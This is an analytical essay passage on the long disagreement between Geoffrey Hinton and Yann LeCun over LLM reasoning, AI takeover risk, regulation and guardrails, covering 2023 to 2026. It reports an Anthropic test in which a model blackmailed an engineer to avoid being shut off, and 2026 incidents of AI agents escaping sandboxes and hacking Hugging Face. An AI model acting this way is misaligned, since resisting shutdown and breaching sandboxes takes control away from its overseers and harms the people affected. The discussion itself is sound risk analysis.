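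LeCun accepted that LLMs have some understanding. In a 2023 discussion with Ng about the proposed pause, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he called it very superficial. In October he placed retrieval and reasoning on a continuum, with LLMs "largely on the retrieval side". Around the end of the year, in posts collected as *Yann LeCun Tweets*, he added that people also fall at different points on this continuum, depending on the task and how deeply they understand it. Two years later, when a moderator asked him and Brown whether LLMs understand meaning, Brown said yes and LeCun said "Sort of". He and Hinton therefore disagree about how much these models understand and whether more text can take them much further.

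### Marcus's verdict

Marcus sided with LeCun on whether language models understand, writing that Hinton "doesn't have a real argument on understanding, just an intuition". On risk and regulation he sided with Hinton, and thought LeCun had no plausible argument, "just a hope". He also agreed with Hinton's complaint about LeCun, because LeCun did not strike him as a great listener.

He is too hard on Hinton over understanding, because Hinton does have an argument and the Othello experiment supports part of it. Marcus's more detailed objections, published about two months later, are better. Hinton had said in a lecture that LLMs' fabrications are no different from human ones, since people misremember all the time. Marcus answered that similar mistakes can have very different causes, and that people rarely invent things wholesale, as ChatGPT did when it generated the claim that he owned a pet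 chicken called Henrietta. He also pointed out that models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text, so the fact that they store weights and not documents supports Hinton's argument less than Hinton thought.

Marcus then made the same accusation against Hinton that Hinton had made against LeCun. He wrote that almost all experts in older styles of AI would deny that LLMs understand much, yet Hinton gave their opinion no weight. The criticism is fair, because if disagreement among peers should have made LeCun less sure about takeover, it should have made Hinton less sure about understanding. Marcus's complaint that Hinton had ignored LeCun's counterargument from the 25 November exchange in the lecture is weaker, because by Marcus's own account the lecture took place in October.

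### LeCun's list, three years later

People may never agree on what "understanding" means, but LeCun also made claims that could be tested. In a post on 23 October 2023, he wrote that LLMs had very limited reasoning and planning abilities and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not fix this (LeCun, 2023). In November he said that the way to make them reliable was to replace word-by-word prediction with planning. In a May 2024 interview with the *Financial Times*, excerpted on Slashdot, he said that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term".

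This was mostly right as a description of the models of 2023, and many people agreed. Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard saying on 1 December that "pretty much" everybody thought current LLMs were not a path to superintelligence, and that planning was the piece that was clearly missing.

"Approximate retrieval" has failed as a forecast about reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science for two decades. Scott Aaronson, who had argued with LeCun about Hinton in 2023, described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A system can't retrieve a construction that nobody has written down. In November an AI system disproved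 the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and the proof passed a computer check, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). If "approximate retrieval" were stretched to cover work like this, it would also cover most of what human mathematicians do.

The results on planning are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents finished, without help, 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Such tasks are hard to finish without some kind of planning, but the agents failed to complete more than half of them unaided. Epoch AI, a research group, tested recent models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and found that they reused existing ideas, relied on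 their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. LeCun could fairly cite those weaknesses as support for his view.

LeCun can also say that size alone did not produce the improvement, since developers also rewarded models for correct answers and let them write out long reasoning before replying. But the long reasoning weakens one of his criticisms. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he was still complaining in July 2025 that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response. A model that writes pages of working for a hard problem and one line for an easy one uses more computation on the hard problem. These systems are also still autoregressive, the kind he had bet against.

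LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, six days after OpenAI released the Unique Games proof, he said that current AI only replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. 박 (2026) reported the remark in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* for the Korean news site iNews24. This large exception covers the simple logic of his A-and-B example and the software work he had said LLMs could help with in early 2024, even though they "really can't plan".

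In a news report reposted on Elektrine, he explains this by saying that coding and mathematics consist of well-defined and predictable problems. But "predictable" is a poor description of a conjecture that experts had failed to resolve for twenty years. A better explanation is that computers can check proofs and run programs, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times without asking a person. Most of what people do can't be checked this way, so LeCun's position is still defensible for tasks where success is hard to measure, but that is a much smaller claim than the one he made in 2023.

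The proofs do not address LeCun's claim about the physical world. "LLMs don't even know how to climb stairs," he wrote in November 2023, and in Seoul he said that robots would need an entirely new kind of AI that could predict what comes next and let them do things nobody had trained them to do. This matters less to Hinton's fear of a takeover than LeCun supposes, because a system that can write software and persuade people could do great damage without such physical skills.

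## Interviews and the Nobel Prize, 2024 and after

In 2024 Hinton and LeCun made their cases mostly in interviews and seldom mentioned each other by name. That March, LeCun spoke for more than two and a half hours on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He names Hinton once in the transcript, as someone he had worked with in the early 2000s to revive unsupervised learning, which is training on unlabelled data. When Fridman asked him to explain the perspective of "AI doomers" and why they were wrong, LeCun answered at length but did not say whether he counted Hinton among them.

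### LeCun's guardrails, March 2024

Much of that answer repeated what LeCun had said in Toronto, orangutans included, but he gave a fuller account of how he would keep AI obedient. He wants to replace LLMs with what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of the actions it might take, and would then choose the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. In simplified form:

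cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking guardrails

LeCun agreed with the people he was criticising that LLMs, which don't work like this, are not controllable.

LeCun's first example of a guardrail was "obey humans", and his second was not to obey them if that would hurt other humans. Fridman said he had heard that before somewhere. "Maybe in a book," LeCun replied, presumably thinking of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, many of which are about such rules going wrong. The second guardrail changes his proposal because it requires a system to judge when an order would hurt someone and then refuse it. People would therefore depend on the system's judgement as well as its obedience.

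LeCun accepted that guardrails would sometimes have unintended results, which engineers would then correct. He called it ridiculous to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everyone. His view is reasonable for a system about as smart as a cat, which is the level he expects to start with. Hinton is worried about a later system that is smart enough to anticipate the correction and has a reason to prevent it.

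Fridman also asked about an AI that could convince anyone of anything, which is close to Hinton's fear that AI will talk people into pulling levers. LeCun answered that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as the manipulator, which will block the message like a spam filter. This defense might work against a foreign government's propaganda, but it would not help if the assistant itself were the manipulator. LeCun expects assistants to handle all of a person's dealings with the digital world.

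LeCun also suggested that many "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good. That may explain some fears about misuse, but Hinton's argument about AI takeover doesn't depend on people being bad.

LeCun was calm about LLMs partly because he thought their errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word, and the errors are independent, it gets through *n* words without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one error per thousand words, that probability is about 37% for a thousand-word answer and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand words. LeCun called independence a very strong assumption. It fails when a model notices a mistake and goes back, as models that write out long reasoning often do, so the formula is weak evidence that LLMs will stay too unreliable to be dangerous.

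### California's SB 1047

The two men took opposite sides on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order.

Hinton supported the bill. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. TIME described another signatory, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, as a pioneer of the free culture movement, so he was unlikely to oppose openness. In September Hinton also signed a letter with employees of leading AI companies,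 who wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for such companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

LeCun opposed the bill in posts on X. He argued, as he had in 2023, that governments should regulate applications and leave research and development alone. He also thought developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people built with their technology.

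This is a serious objection, because a company that publishes a model's weights can't supervise what people do with them. But the bill would not have covered any model Meta had released by then. Meta's largest model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, less than half the threshold. LeCun's objection applied to later models, the same ones Hinton wanted someone to test.

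LeCun had accused OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture with Hinton's unwitting help. But OpenAI and LeCun both opposed SB 1047, the most important American AI bill of the year, which Hinton supported. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the bill because the company thought it would slow innovation. This counts against LeCun's accusation but doesn't disprove it, since a company can oppose one rule and still lobby for another that suits it better.

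Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. Hinton and LeCun don't seem to have ever responded to each other by name about the bill.

### The Nobel Prize

Nine days later Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) credits both men with using tools from physics to build the foundations of machine learning.

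Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and, when given a damaged or partial one, settles into the closest stored pattern. Hinton's Boltzmann machine, invented with David Ackley and Terry Sejnowski, adds hidden units that receive no direct input, and learns which patterns are likely. Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning* explains that the Boltzmann machine's probabilities come from the physics of gases: a state with energy *E* occurs with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*E*/*T*</sup>, where *T* acts as a temperature, so low-energy states are the most common.

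Today's language models are not Boltzmann machines. Meyer (2024), in *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, wrote that the design proved "nowhere near as scalable" as modern systems. Meyer added that Hinton is better known for his work with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on training networks with many layers. Some physicists were annoyed by the award, and the most popular comment on Reddit's physics forum called the link to physics tenuous. Hinton told Meyer he was very surprised to win because he was not a physicist.

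LeCun congratulated the winners on X the same day. Capacity Media printed part of his post, which began "Congrats John and Geoff!" and called both men former colleagues. LeCun recalled doing his postdoc in Hinton's lab and then joining Bell Labs, where Hopfield worked part-time. He said Hopfield was the reason LeCun's department there was studying neural networks. The printed part does not mention AI risk.

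Bengio's tribute was longer and more technical. In the University of Toronto's *Congratulations pour in for Geoffrey Hinton after Nobel win*, he says the winners connected physics and AI through ideas such as energy and temperature, and that their work led him to choose neural networks as a graduate student. Ng took credit for being the first to call Hinton the "Godfather of Deep Learning".

At a press conference Hinton said he thought of the prize as recognising "a large community of people" who had worked on neural networks for many years before the networks worked really well. That description fits LeCun, though Hinton didn't name him. He also said he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, a reference to Ilya Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Hinton offered half of his share of the prize money to Sejnowski, who refused, so they used it to set up a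 prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

The work honoured by the Nobel Prize is closer to LeCun's current plans than to the LLMs that frightened Hinton. LeCun told Fridman that AI should reason with an energy function, which is low when an answer fits a question and high when it does not. The system would adjust its answer to make the energy as low as possible, much as a Hopfield network lowers its energy to recall a memory, and the guardrails would be part of the function it minimises.

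Neither man changed his argument after the prize. That month, the *Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S.," he said, as TechSpot reported.

Hinton was interviewed in Stockholm on 6 December. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says people are crazy if they think either that "it's all going to be fine" or that AI will inevitably take over. Without mentioning LeCun, he closely describes LeCun's position when he says that some people expect to stay in control because they will build the systems that way. He replies that engineers only write the code for how a network learns, and the network gets its structure from data. He therefore compares making it behave to raising a child, which mostly depends on showing good examples.

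This describes LLMs well, but LeCun had already agreed that LLMs are uncontrollable. Whether it applies to his own design is less clear, since engineers would write at least part of that design's objective by hand.

In the same interview Hinton credited his success to having stuck with neural networks when nearly everyone in computer science thought they were nonsense. He advised young researchers not to give up an unusual idea until they have worked out why it is wrong, and added, "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say." This is in tension with his complaint in November 2023 that LeCun gave almost no weight to other experts. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher who backs an unpopular idea mostly risks his own time, whereas someone who is wrong about extinction puts everybody else at risk. But LeCun also spent years on an unpopular idea, and that could have taught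 him to discount other people's opinions too.

The Nobel Prize gave Hinton a bigger audience, and interviewers began introducing him as a laureate. But the award is little evidence about the risk of AI takeover, since the committee was judging work from the 1980s.

### Consecutive days in Geneva, July 2025

The organisers of a conference in Geneva planned to have the two men debate AI's risks on stage in July 2025, but the moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, told the audience that this hadn't worked out. Thompson interviewed LeCun on 8 July and Hinton on 9 July, and put LeCun's arguments to Hinton.

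In Digital Watch's transcript, Thompson identifies two differences between LeCun and Hinton: LeCun thinks there are limits to what current AI can become, and he thinks an AI is very unlikely to act against its creator's interests. LeCun said future systems would be "safe by construction" because they could only pursue their objective within their guardrails. He added that how to "design or train" the objectives and guardrails was an unsolved problem. He said the chance of an AI doing something dangerous to at least some people was about the same as the chance of the next jetliner blowing up.

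Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs official approval, but that chatbots don't because they pose little risk of major harm. This is consistent with his view that governments should regulate products, but it doesn't address general-purpose agents, which people can use for almost anything and no agency approves for a particular use.

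Thompson asked Hinton about LeCun's claim that AI lacks a world model and can't plan. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Hinton answered that "it's improving on all those fronts". He added that language models were already very good at persuading people.

On the second argument, Thompson said LeCun thought people would have to design bad intentions into an AI. Hinton gave the example of a language model that had decided to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, though nobody had trained it to do that. The case came from a test by the AI company Anthropic, with an invented engineer and a scenario that left the model few other options. The test shows that a model can turn to blackmail without anyone designing it to, which is enough to refute LeCun's claim as Thompson put it, but it doesn't show that such behaviour is common. LeCun could answer that this is one more reason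 to abandon LLMs.

Hinton also explained why he thinks digital intelligence may be better than ours. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights. By his figures, copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits at a time, at least ten billion times the roughly 100 bits a person conveys in a sentence. The ratio exaggerates the advantage, because many of those bits are redundant and listeners can interpret a sentence using what they already know. But thousands of people can't merge what they have learned in anything like this way, and LeCun doesn't address this advantage in his arguments about drives.

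Their forecasts had moved closer together. In December 2024 Hinton put a 50% chance on AI becoming smarter than people within roughly 4 to 19 years. LeCun had told Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In Geneva he said it might come "possibly within the next decade", though it would probably take longer. In 2023 he had said Hinton was alarmed because Hinton now expected human-level AI in perhaps 20 years. By 2025 LeCun thought it might come in half that time but was still not alarmed, so timing can't be their main disagreement.

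### Maternal instincts

LeCun and Hinton came closest to agreeing in August 2025, after Hinton spoke at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control. Hinton said a mother controlled by her baby is the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

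LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of an idea he had been putting forward for years, and he described his objective-driven design again. The two guardrails he thought most important were submission to humans and empathy. He also wanted many simple guardrails, such as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife, which he said would be the equivalent of instincts in animals.

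Hinton and LeCun both want AI to have built-in concern for people, but they disagree about subservience. The headline of midian182's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* presents only the agreement. LeCun wants people to be in charge, and subservience is one of his two main guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton said keeping machines permanently subservient won't work. He expects people to depend on AI as a baby depends on its mother, and hopes that AI will be kind.

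Neither man has shown how to build what he wants. Hinton's example of a mother and her baby is weaker than it sounds because, as he had explained in Stockholm, a mother isn't much more intelligent than her baby, and it took a lot of evolution to make the arrangement work. LeCun wants to hardwire empathy, but an engineer can't write down a formula for it. The system would have to learn from data what people are and what hurts them. Its makers would not know exactly what it had learned, so Hinton's point about learned systems would apply to LeCun's guardrails too.

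LeCun noted that, as a useful side effect of parental instincts, people and many animals also care for helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. The example offers limited reassurance, because people still eat many animals of those species.

The two had also come closer to agreeing that AI could defend people against other AI. In Geneva, Hinton called for international institutes to ensure that the most powerful AIs are benevolent, so that those AIs can control any malevolent ones, "because we won't be able to". LeCun had long predicted that good AIs would police bad ones, but he expected the good AIs to take orders from people.

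### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models, which are systems meant to predict how the physical world will change. His departure is a partial test of whether he played down AI's dangers to suit Meta, which gave its models away.

LeCun's opinion of the danger did not change. In May 2026 he discussed his differences with Hinton and Bengio in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), an episode whose full title ends "& Why Hinton is Wrong". He also said that, contrary to what many people believed, he had no technical influence on Meta's Llama models, and he predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. As in 2023, he called LLMs intrinsically unsafe, and Hinton would probably agree with him about that.

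So Meta's interests probably don't explain LeCun's views. He still has a commercial interest, since AMI Labs is selling an alternative to LLMs, which is a reason for caution about his claim that LLMs are a dead end. That interest is less relevant to his statements about extinction.

LeCun has been more modest about jobs than about extinction. In April 2026, after Dario Amodei had predicted heavy job losses, LeCun told people on X not to listen to "him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic" but to economists, as Business Today (2026) reported. Hinton had given much the same warning about himself in Geneva, saying he was a scientist and not an economist.

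In October 2026, LeCun told *Fortune* that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that he also had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

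Hinton had cited escapes from sandboxes that August as evidence for his side. His argument does not depend on the agents wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun may be right that they had no such desire and that better engineering would have stopped them, but if they broke through a barrier because it helped them finish a task, they did what Hinton had predicted.
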